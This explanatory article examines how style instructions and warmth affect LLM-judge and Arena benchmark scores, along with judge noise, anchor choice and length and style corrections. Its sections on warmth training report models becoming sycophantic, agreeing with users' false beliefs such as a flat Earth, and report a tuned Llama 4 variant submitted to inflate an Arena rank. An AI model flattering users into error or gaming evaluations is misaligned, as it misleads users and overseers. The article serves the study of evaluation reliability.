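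A friendly tone can't influence a program that compares numbers, so Llama's extra answers really were correct, and its baseline score clearly understated what it could do. Shi and colleagues think the long, detailed prompt may have helped the model structure its reasoning. It's also possible that the baseline prompt, which asks for direct and concise answers, had discouraged the model from writing out its working. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 91.5% to 84.6%, so warmth doesn't always improve arithmetic.

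How pleasant a product is to use also affects whether people choose it. If most users prefer a friendly answer to a curt one with the same content, a benchmark of user satisfaction can correctly score the friendly answer higher.

### An instruction doesn't teach the model anything

Whether a higher score is a real improvement depends on what people use leaderboards for. Many readers want to know which model to build on. Anyone can add "be warm and supportive" to any model's prompt in a few seconds, and the model gains no knowledge or skill from it. If model A passes model B because only A's developer added the line, the new ranking reflects a difference between prompts, and adding the line to B might reverse it.

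Both positions can be right because they concern different claims. A score can support a claim about an answer, about a model together with its prompt, or about the model's ability. In the Llama example, "This solution is correct" is a claim about one answer, and it's true whatever prompt produced it. "Llama with the Global Warmth prompt solves 65% of GSM8K" is a claim about a model together with its prompt, and it matters to a company that plans to run that combination. "Llama is better at school mathematics than a model that solves 50%" is a claim about ability. The 65% doesn't establish it, because the other model might also improve with a longer prompt.

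If only one developer adds the instruction and its model gives better answers as a result, the judge is right to score them higher, but the ranking may still be wrong about which model is more capable. Leaderboards that list only model names encourage readers to draw conclusions about ability, which are the hardest to support.

Leaving out the instruction doesn't make the comparison neutral either. Developers train some models to be warm and others to be brisk, so a model can rank low on an empathy benchmark because of a default tone that a one-sentence instruction would change. Running every model without a system prompt fairly tests how they behave by default, but not what they can do.

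### Warm models made more factual errors

So far we have assumed that a warmer manner doesn't change the rest of the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues provide the main evidence that it might, although most of their results concern training rather than prompt instructions.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and facts. The researchers then trained five models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations. They compared each trained model with its original on 500 questions apiece from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and MedQA (medicine), and on 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories.

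The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. After the warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

The researchers also asked the questions in other forms. In some, the user mentioned an emotion, a relationship with the model or how much the answer mattered. In others, the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

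| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (average of three) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's headline finding is that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models. The average increase on plain questions was only 7.4 points, so that range seems to describe the worse-affected models and conditions. An increase of 7.4 points is still large for models that started with few errors. Averaged across the four tasks, the error rate rose by about 60% relative to the original rate.

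The questions that include a user's wrong belief measure sycophancy. Each model answered every question with and without the belief, so the questions it would have got wrong anyway cancel out. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm the wrong belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

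Several checks make it less likely that the training simply damaged the models. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests and refused harmful requests about as often. Adjusting for the warm models' shorter answers reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The three cold models ranged from 3 points more errors than their originals to 13 points fewer. They made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

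### Asking for warmth had a smaller effect than training for it

In one experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues used a prompt instead of training. They gave the original Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o the Global Warmth prompt, which ends with an instruction for the model to change only its communication style.

Accuracy could fall here too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent across models and tasks. The largest, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came when the user stated a wrong belief. When Shi and colleagues used the same prompt on GPT-4o-mini, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. A program marked those answers by matching text, so wordier phrasing may explain some of that drop.

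A request for warmth can therefore make a model less accurate, but the range of 10 to 30 points is not an estimate of a prompt's effect.

### Was warmth the cause?

Shi and colleagues dispute the explanation for the training results. Ibrahim and colleagues had compared warm replies with cold ones, but not with the unaltered originals. In Shi and colleagues' training experiment, models trained on the original replies lost about as much accuracy as those trained on warm replies, and sometimes more. Llama 8B's TruthfulQA score fell by 9 points either way. A small DeepSeek model lost 27 points on GSM8K after training on the original replies and 23 after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between the long, casual conversations used for training and the single-question tests.

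The two studies may not conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues found that cold training did little harm to three fairly large models. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, and used nearly ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose more from any extra training. Neither study included the other's control, so it's still unclear how much of the loss comes from warmth itself.

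After training on warm replies, the DeepSeek model's judged empathy on CounselBench rose from 3.55 to 4.49 out of 5, but its share of correct answers on MedQA fell from 68% to 59%. The model would look much improved on a leaderboard that showed only the empathy score. Its answers probably did sound more empathetic, but it would be wrong to take the higher score as a sign of better medical advice.

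### Do judges reward what the user wanted?

The person who receives a reply in an emotional conversation may be the best judge of it. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) collected 200 conversations in which 11 American adults talked with unidentified chatbots about subjects such as money, family and health. Afterwards, the participants went through each conversation turn by turn, marking changes in their mood, answering yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done and what they would have liked it to do, and writing the reply they would have wanted. They then compared three replies: the chatbot's original, a version that took their stated preferences into account, and their own.

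At each turn in the transcripts, eleven newer models each wrote a reply, and Mistral Large graded each reply from 1 to 7 on overall quality, emotional appropriateness, helpfulness and tone. The eleven models also predicted what the participant had felt and which of the three replies the participant had preferred.

The judge's grades were a poor guide to how well a model understood the participant. Across 2,200 results, one for each model in each conversation, the correlation between the grade and success at predicting preferences was only 0.12, and no other measure had a correlation above 0.25 with the grade. For example, GPT-5.4 earned a slightly higher average grade than Xiaomi's MiMo v2 Pro (0.81 against 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1). But MiMo predicted participants' preferences correctly in 60% of comparisons, while GPT-5.4 did so in 47%, a little worse than guessing.

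This is weaker evidence against the judge than it might seem. The participants never rated the new models' replies, so we don't know whether they would have agreed with the grades. A model could also write good replies and still be bad at predicting preferences. And grades and prediction success agree better when averaged by model than they do in individual conversations. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.56. Two Claude Opus models rank highest on both measures, and Qwen 2.5 72B ranks last on both.

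Two smaller runs show that grades can change without a matching change in understanding. When Lubrano and colleagues had the models also write out their reasoning, grades rose for Mistral Large, Qwen and Grok 4, but these models did not get better at predicting preferences. In another run, each model received the participant's psychological profile. Claude Opus 4.7 then predicted preferences better than any model in any other run, yet its average grade fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The researchers suspect that the judge was reacting to a change in output format. These runs used only 50 and 25 conversations, and neither tested a request for warmth, but they are a reason to be cautious about a judge's grade for emotional skill.

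The study also suggests that there may be no correct amount of warmth, since a reply that comforts one upset person may irritate another. Three other people tried to predict the participants' preferences in seven of the conversations. They were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time and barely agreed with one another.

### Voters like a cheerful tone

Despite these individual differences, one could define improvement by what most people prefer. Chatbot Arena has collected more votes than any laboratory study could, and developers of LLM judges often check their judges against those votes. If voters favour warm answers, a judge that scores such answers higher is at least matching human preferences.

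In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues examined how voters respond to tone. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbots' answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive, ignoring the mood of the user's messages. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers did so 59% of the time. Those rates correspond to leads of about 98 and 60 Elo points.

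Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors type requests such as "Roast me" and want the chatbot to play along.

These win rates reflect every difference between two answers, not only tone. Better models may also be more cheerful, so Chen and colleagues estimated the influence of several features at once. The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.042 when they included only tone and emojis, and 0.029 when they added length and formatting. Roughly a third of the apparent effect therefore came from length and formatting, which tend to accompany a cheerful tone. Emojis had almost no effect of their own. Length had a much larger coefficient than tone, 0.238, although the comparison depends on how the researchers scaled each feature.

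They acknowledge that this analysis can't rule out other differences in quality. Still, adjusting for style and tone moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 down the leaderboard and the more subdued Claude 3.7 up.

### The Llama 4 that voters saw

That experimental version had already caused a dispute. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this put Maverick slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the Arena version, which Meta had labelled as optimized for conversation, wasn't the one the public could download.

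LMArena, the organisation behind the site, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. It said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The published answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The customised model ranked 2nd, or 5th with style control, which estimates how it would have scored if its answers had matched its opponents' in length and formatting. The standard Maverick later entered the Arena and ranked 32nd.

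Adjusting for length and formatting accounts for only three places of the fall from 2nd to 32nd. The rest could come from tone, greater skill at the things visitors ask for, or both, so we can't assume it measures the value of a charming manner. Ranks also exaggerate the difference because, as The Decoder points out, many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. Meta had submitted a separately tuned model, not the public one with an extra instruction, so the case doesn't show what a system prompt would do.

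Luck may also have contributed. Singh and colleagues identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on the Arena before the release. If Meta chose the variant that scored best, chance would have raised its score. Yann LeCun later admitted, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

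### Popular answers aren't always better

Human votes can confirm that people like a style without confirming that the answers improved. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on chatbots' habits of speech, describes findings that people often give higher ratings to answers that match their stated views. Training a model to earn such ratings can make it less truthful. A voter who holds a false belief is unlikely to penalise an answer that agrees with it. The user in the flat-Earth example, for instance, might well prefer the warm reply.

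An LLM judge that agreed perfectly with the voters would have the same weakness. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting to the Arena rather than general progress. Some of the gain may still be real skill at the kinds of prompts Arena visitors type, since Arena-Hard draws its questions from the Arena.

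## How large are the effects beside judge noise and the gaps between models?

A style instruction matters more on a leaderboard when the models' scores are close together, and its effect is easier to detect when judge noise is low. The measured effects, the gaps between models and the noise are easier to compare on one scale.

### The effects in Elo points

A win rate p against the anchor corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)) Elo points. Llama-3.1-70B scored 44.5% on Arena-Hard by default, which puts it 38.4 points below the anchor. With the request for detail it scored 53.5%, or 24.4 points above the anchor, so the instruction added about 63 points. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the detailed version would beat the default one 59% of the time.

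The table shows Li and colleagues' other results, converted in the same way. Each figure is the change from the model's default score.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini-1.5-Flash | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | +63 | +15 | +24 |
| As much markdown as possible | +3 | −40 | −11 |
| Chatty | −1 | −93 | −65 |
| No markdown | −50 | −143 | −54 |

On AlpacaEval, asking for detail raised the scores of five of the six models that Dubois and colleagues tested by 64 to 102 Elo points. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate went from 22.9% when asked to be concise to 64.3% when asked for detail, a difference of about 313 Elo points.

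These conversions are approximate. Arena-Hard's score gives extra weight to heavy losses, and AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities, so neither score is a simple count of wins. Elo points from different benchmarks also aren't interchangeable. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 64 points on AlpacaEval from a request for detail, but only 24 from a similar request on Arena-Hard, where the prompts are harder and the anchor is a different model. So we can't compare a 63-point gain on Arena-Hard with a 63-point gap on Chatbot Arena, where people vote.

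The table can't include the experiments on warmth and listening because they used rubric scores, which can't be converted to win rates. The closest entry is the request to be chatty.

### Overtaking GPT-4 with one sentence

Adding one sentence that asked for detail raised Claude 2.1's AlpacaEval score from 15.7% to 24.4%. On the leaderboard of 19 March 2024, the higher score would have put it above GPT-4 (23.6%) and at least six other entries, including Mistral Large (21.4%) and its predecessor, Claude 2 (17.2%).

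This assumes that the other models kept their default prompts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained nearly as much from the same instruction, so if every developer had asked for detail, the leaderboard would have looked much more like the original. Claude 2.1's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4 could also be chance, but its seven-point lead over Claude 2 is less likely to be.

### The same judge can give a different verdict

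People usually try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero. Ayyagari (2026) tested how well this works in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. Ten models answered the prompts of three benchmarks once, and each of four judges graded the stored answers ten times. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts, and the average score each judge gave on MT-Bench.

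| Judge | Verdicts that differ, Arena-Hard (%) | Verdicts that differ, AlpacaEval (%) | Average MT-Bench mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | not completed | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 | 8.33 |

Most changes in verdict come from close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons. In the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Haiku's near-perfect consistency may be partly an artefact, because Ayyagari didn't prevent the cloud service from returning stored replies.

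Much of this noise cancels out in the average. Gemini's top three and top five contained the same models in every run, although Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval, swapped places in four of the ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and the models in its Arena-Hard top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty than the judge does. To estimate this uncertainty, Ayyagari redrew the benchmark's prompts at random 20,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores each time. The order of two models next to each other in the ranking counted as unresolved if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the draws. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval were unresolved. Removing the judge's randomness from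 the calculation changed neither count.

Ayyagari concludes that a gap of less than 3 percentage points on Arena-Hard, or 0.2 marks on MT-Bench, is too small to support a claim that one model is better. Near the middle of the scale, 3 percentage points are about 21 Elo points. Only Llama's gain from the request for detail reaches this threshold, too. The comparison is rough because the threshold depends on the models and prompts in Ayyagari's study. A style probe also requires new answers for each arm, which adds variation that Ayyagari's stored answers don't have.

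Yorke found far more disagreement on individual prompts. GPT-4.1 compared stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard's second version. Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts between two runs.

This is partly because Yorke chose two closely matched models, so many prompts were close calls. Each outcome also combined two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. The judge's written reasoning may also contribute, since only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed on repeat runs in setups that asked for the verdict alone.

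### Why a small effect can still change the order

The average in Yorke's experiment barely moved because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Between the first two runs, results for 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. A judge's preference for a style, by contrast, favours the same model each time, so repeating the evaluation and averaging the results reduces the random noise but not the style effect.

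On a crowded leaderboard, a small shift can change the ranking. Yorke's three identical runs differed by little more than a point, or about 8 Elo points. Yet GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in those runs when scored by Arena-Hard's own method against 27 other models, because several models close to it in the ranking were within about two points.

Suppose five models score 50.0, 50.5, 51.0, 51.5 and 52.0. The developer of the last-placed model adds a style instruction worth 2.4 points, or 12 extra wins in 500 comparisons, which moves the model from last to first. The gain is still below Ayyagari's three-point threshold, so a single evaluation would probably not show that it was real.

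Models also differ in style without any instruction, and those differences can decide how they rank. In Ayyagari's data, all three judges that completed AlpacaEval ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. But on the prompts where Opus's answer was about as long as the anchor's, the judges Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus.

### Changing the judge's instructions

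People who run a benchmark also have to choose the wording of the grading prompt, the scale and the judge model. Yorke measured the effect of the wording by having GPT-4.1 grade the same stored answers with eight different prompts. The prompts combined three choices: Arena-Hard's usual criteria or ones that put accuracy first, reasoning before the verdict or the verdict alone, and a description of the task as coding assistance or no description.

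Asking the judge for only a verdict lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4.1 points (95% interval 2.5 to 5.7), or about 28 Elo points. The judge rarely reversed which answer it preferred, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The verdict-only prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

Putting accuracy first changed the average by only half a point, which could easily be chance. But 26.9% of the outcomes changed, 6.7 percentage points more than repeating the two setups would explain. Verdicts can therefore change more than repetition would explain even when the average barely changes.

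*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared a wider range of designs on simpler tasks. Ten models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity, using three levels of instruction and four rating scales. After the ratings were converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating from a typical design was within 0.11 points of the human average.

Changing the scale alone, however, shifted toxicity ratings by an average of 0.19 points and in one case by 0.93. Most of the shift came from a scale of −3 to 3, on which judges gave higher toxicity ratings, perhaps because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. More detailed instructions reduced the effect.

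In a second task, the judges saw a reference answer and marked 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and more detailed instructions hardly changed that figure. But the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the shortest instructions to 52.4% with the longest. The choice of judge model made the most difference in both tasks. Asking for less reasoning, which the researchers tried only in the second task, had no meaningful effect.

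Changing the rating scale can shift scores by about as much as some effects of warmth. It shifted toxicity ratings by about 3% of the range on average, and by over 15% in the largest case. Asking for moderate warmth instead of simple politeness raised empathy marks on CounselBench by about 7% of the range.

Using the same judge and grading prompt in every arm of a style probe can cancel a general shift in marks, but not differences in how strongly judges react to a style. For example, the instruction to listen instead of advising raised GPT-5's mark for restraint more than twice as much with one judge as with two others. Comparing scores from separate studies is even riskier, because both the general level of marks and the reaction to style may differ.

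### Choosing the anchor model

When a benchmark ranks models by comparing each with a fixed opponent, called the anchor, the ranking also depends on the choice of anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. Five judges compared every pair of models, making about 866,000 comparisons in all. The researchers checked how well each anchor's ranking matched the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

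They measured agreement with the human voters' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, tau was 0.505 for the best anchor and 0.200 for the worst. Ignoring ties, the best anchor put about 75% of model pairs in the same order as the human voters, and the worst put about 60%. Across the five judges, the gap in tau between the best and worst anchors ranged from 0.18 to 0.31. The gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18 when they compared all pairs directly, so the choice of anchor can matter as much as the choice of judge.

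Very strong and very weak models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about which of the other models was better. A mid-strength anchor separates the other models more often because it beats some and loses to others.

Even with the best anchor, 39% of the comparisons didn't distinguish between two models. Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it takes more than 1,000 to detect a small advantage, in which one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate the two.

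A strong anchor could hide a style effect in the same way. If it beats both the plain and the warm answer to a prompt, the win rate stays the same even if the judge prefers the warm answer to the plain one. With an anchor close in quality to the tested model, tone could change the result on more prompts.

### When marks are already near the maximum

Rubric scoring has a similar problem at the top of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the ten models in Ayyagari's study an average of 9.58 out of 10 on MT-Bench, so no instruction could have raised that average by more than 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64, which leaves room for an increase of up to 2.36. A style effect could therefore appear in Claude's scores but not in Gemini's, even if both judges had the same bias toward the style.

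Pairwise comparison can reveal a preference that marks out of 10 hide. Suppose a judge gives 80 of 100 plain answers a 10 and the other 20 a 9. If a friendly tone earns one extra mark, the average can rise only from 9.8 to 10, because 80 answers already have full marks. When the same judge compares the friendly and plain versions directly, it may pick the friendly one 65 times out of 100, a lead of about 108 Elo points.

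Existing benchmarks differ in the way this example suggests. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models and found that the 95% intervals didn't overlap for 87.4% of the pairs on Arena-Hard, but only 22.6% on MT-Bench. Arena-Hard's prompts are also harder and more numerous, so the grading method doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a style instruction that leaves an MT-Bench score unchanged might visibly change an Arena-Hard score.

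### Finding no effect in a small test

Llama's Arena-Hard score hardly changed when the model was told to be chatty, but the test could easily have missed a real gain or loss of two points. A difference that size is enough to move a model several places on a leaderboard where scores are close together.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked judges to evaluate the same material under two equivalent instructions, and repeated one instruction unchanged to measure ordinary noise. In an earlier version, with three judges from one company, rewording the instruction had no meaningful effect on judgments of factual accuracy. The new version shows how such a small study can mislead. With 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on factual accuracy by an average of 5.7 percentage points beyond the noise. For coherence ratings on a five-point scale, the reduction was 18.1 percentage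 points, although more than half of it disappeared when the researchers merged the five ratings into "high" and "low".

Bellibatlu and colleagues also calculated the smallest effect that each combination of judge and task could reliably detect. In 36 of the 87 combinations they considered readable, the estimated effect was below this minimum. They call such results "uninformative rather than null".

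A noisy judge can look more robust to rewording than a consistent one. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through a direct connection, its repeated verdicts matched 99.8% of the time, and rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 points. When the same model worked inside an agent program that sent it items in batches, its repeated verdicts matched only 68.4% of the time, and the apparent drop from rewording was 12.4 points. The drop was smaller because the verdicts already varied so much that there was less agreement to lose. A style probe that counts changed verdicts also needs to measure how often repeated verdicts match when the style stays the same, because an erratic judge could otherwise appear unaffected by style.

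## Which corrections stop style instructions from raising scores?

The best-tested corrections adjust the judge's verdicts afterwards, without changing the judge. AlpacaEval adjusts for length, and Arena-Hard adjusts for length and markdown. Each benchmark's developers tested their correction on the instructed answers whose raw scores appear above, so we can check how much of the effect it removed. Neither correction measures warmth or challenge, and there is less evidence on other remedies.

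### How length control works

Dubois and colleagues estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the anchor's. They use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up several influences and turns the sum t into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which the Bradley-Terry model also uses.

For a tested model m, an anchor b and an instruction x, the regression is

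P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

- θm and θb are the general strengths of the two models.
- ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of the anchor's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences across all instructions. The function tanh flattens large values, so the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred. The weight φ expresses how much length matters for this pair of models.
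- γx is the difficulty of instruction x for the anchor, and ψm − ψb determines how much that difficulty changes m's chances.

The calculation has three steps. A program first estimates the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all models on the leaderboard. It then fits the remaining values for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. Finally, it sets ΔL to zero, which makes the length term vanish, and averages the predictions over the 805 instructions:

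length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that θm − θb is −1, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the model's predicted chance of winning is 40%. Without the length term, it would be 27%.

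The result still behaves like a win rate. For example, swapping the two models turns a score of 27% into 73%.

### Length control removed much of the effect

The table shows the adjusted win rates for the six models that Dubois and colleagues had asked for concise and detailed answers.

| Model | Concise (%) | Default (%) | Detailed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
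| Claude 2.1 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Across the six models, the adjustment reduced the normalised standard deviation from 25% to 10%. GPT-4 Turbo's raw scores ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and Mixtral's adjusted scores hardly varied.

After the correction, asking for detail still raises Claude 2.1's score by 5 points, or about 43 Elo points, compared with 96 before. On the March 2024 leaderboard, that gain would have moved it past at least seven entries, including Claude 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It would not have moved it past Mistral Large or the main GPT-4 entry, both of which it passed on raw scores.

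Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, but the correction may also be incomplete. If an instruction makes nearly every answer much longer, the length term is about the same for every prompt, and the regression can hardly distinguish the effect of length from the model's general strength. Dubois and colleagues also put a mild penalty on large values of φ, the weight on length, so when the source of a gain is unclear, the regression tends to attribute it to the model's strength.

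Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Human voters also favour longer answers, so agreement with them can't prove that the corrected scores reflect only quality.

Dubois and colleagues compared their correction with two simpler methods. One averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer was longer than the anchor's and one for prompts where it was shorter. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Both reduced the normalised standard deviation only to 15%. A correction can also create new ways to deliberately manipulate scores. Dubois and colleagues found one such weakness in theirs, which they reduced but didn't eliminate.

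### Style control adds markdown

The idea of controlling for formatting as well as length came from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard with human judges. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high there and Claude so low, and found that adjusting for length and markdown changed the ranking. Li and colleagues applied the same method to the LLM judge's verdicts on Arena-Hard.

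They add four style terms to the Bradley-Terry model. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + c1z1 + c2z2 + c3z3 + c4z4)

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, either length in tokens or the density of headings, bold text or lists. Each c is that feature's weight. A program finds the strengths and weights that best fit all the recorded verdicts. The adjusted score uses only the strengths, as if every z were zero.

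For a feature with value fA in one answer and fB in the other, the difference is

z = (fA − fB) / (fA + fB)

which the program then rescales so that the four features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat these two cases alike, because both differ by 20 tokens.

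The adjusted Arena-Hard scores are:

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini-1.5-Flash | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 75.5 | 33.2 |
| Detailed | 39.8 | 71.2 | 28.9 |
| As much markdown as possible | 34.9 | 69.3 | 27.9 |
| Chatty | 39.5 | 61.5 | 27.3 |
| No markdown | 39.9 | 62.5 | 30.4 |

After the adjustment, every model scores highest with no instruction. The request for detail had raised Llama's score by 9 points, but now lowers it by about 2. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the adjusted scores by changing length or markdown. That fits their data, but they tried only four instructions on three models, with one judge.

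### Did the answers get worse, or did the correction go too far?

A perfect correction would give the instructed versions the same score as the default if their content were equally good. Instead, all twelve instructed versions score lower. Most of Llama's losses are about 2 points, within the usual uncertainty on Arena-Hard, but its 6.8-point loss under heavy markdown is harder to attribute to noise.

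Llama's raw scores were almost the same with heavy markdown as with no instruction. If the extra formatting raised the judge's scores, the content must have been worse to produce a tie, and the adjusted score is right to be lower. Adding headings might well make a model's explanations less clear. But if the default answers already got full credit for formatting, the extra markdown didn't raise the score, and the correction was wrong to deduct points for it.

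This second error can occur because the formula applies the same weights to every model and assumes that more formatting keeps helping at the same rate. The regression also estimates the weight for length partly from prompts on which a model wrote more than usual, and those answers may be longer because they contain more useful information. If so, the correction for length removes some of the credit the model deserves for that information.

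A third possibility is that the opening words shared by all four instructions made the answers slightly worse.

One could test for overcorrection by using a program to strip the markdown from a model's stored answers and then judging both versions. Since the words are identical, an accurate correction should give both versions the same adjusted score. If the formatted version scored lower after adjustment, the correction would be too strong. Li and colleagues report no such test.

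Style control reportedly raised the rank correlation between Arena-Hard and human votes from 0.95 to 0.99, but the human votes had also been adjusted for style. The result shows that the judge and the voters agree once both rankings have had the same adjustment, but it can't show whether that adjustment is too strong.

### Why these corrections miss warmth and challenge

If a warm prompt makes answers longer, length control removes some of the score gain, but it leaves any reward for the warm tone. Length control may even raise the score if the prompt makes answers shorter, because it tends to raise the scores of models with short answers. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did write shorter replies than the originals.

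A trait outside the controlled features, such as chattiness, can keep its effect. Telling Gemini to be chatty lowered its score by 10.4 points before style control and by 14 points after it. With style control, the normalised standard deviation across each model's five versions fell from 15% to 7% for GPT-3.5 and from 11% to 6% for Llama, but only from 9% to 8% for Gemini.

Dubois and colleagues point out that anyone can add other features to the regression. To correct for tone, the leaderboard would need a numerical measure of each answer's tone, and a program can't count warmth the way it counts tokens. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, used a language model to label tone. "Positive" meant friendly, supportive, pleasant or slightly cheerful, and "negative" meant slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated.

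These labels would be a poor measure of challenge. An answer that kindly points out a flaw in the user's plan is both supportive and mildly critical, but the scheme allows only one label. A benchmark would need a separate measure, such as whether the answer disputes something the user said.

The labels should also come from a different model than the judge, and people should check a sample of them. Otherwise a judge that likes an answer might also label it as warmer. Random mistakes in the labels make the estimated effect of tone look smaller than it is, so the correction would remove only part of the reward for warmth.

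Even with accurate labels, the regression will count some of the better models' quality as an effect of tone if those models also happen to be warmer on the prompts where they do well. Comparing answers with the same content but different tones would give a cleaner estimate. The effect of tone probably also varies between prompts, since sympathy may help an answer about grief but not one about a spreadsheet. A single weight for the whole benchmark could therefore overcorrect some answers and undercorrect others.

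On a benchmark that grades empathy, such as EQ-Bench, the correction could remove part of what it measures. Setting the difference in warmth to zero estimates how well a model would comfort people if it were as warm as its opponent, so a model that won because it was better at comforting people could lose its lead.

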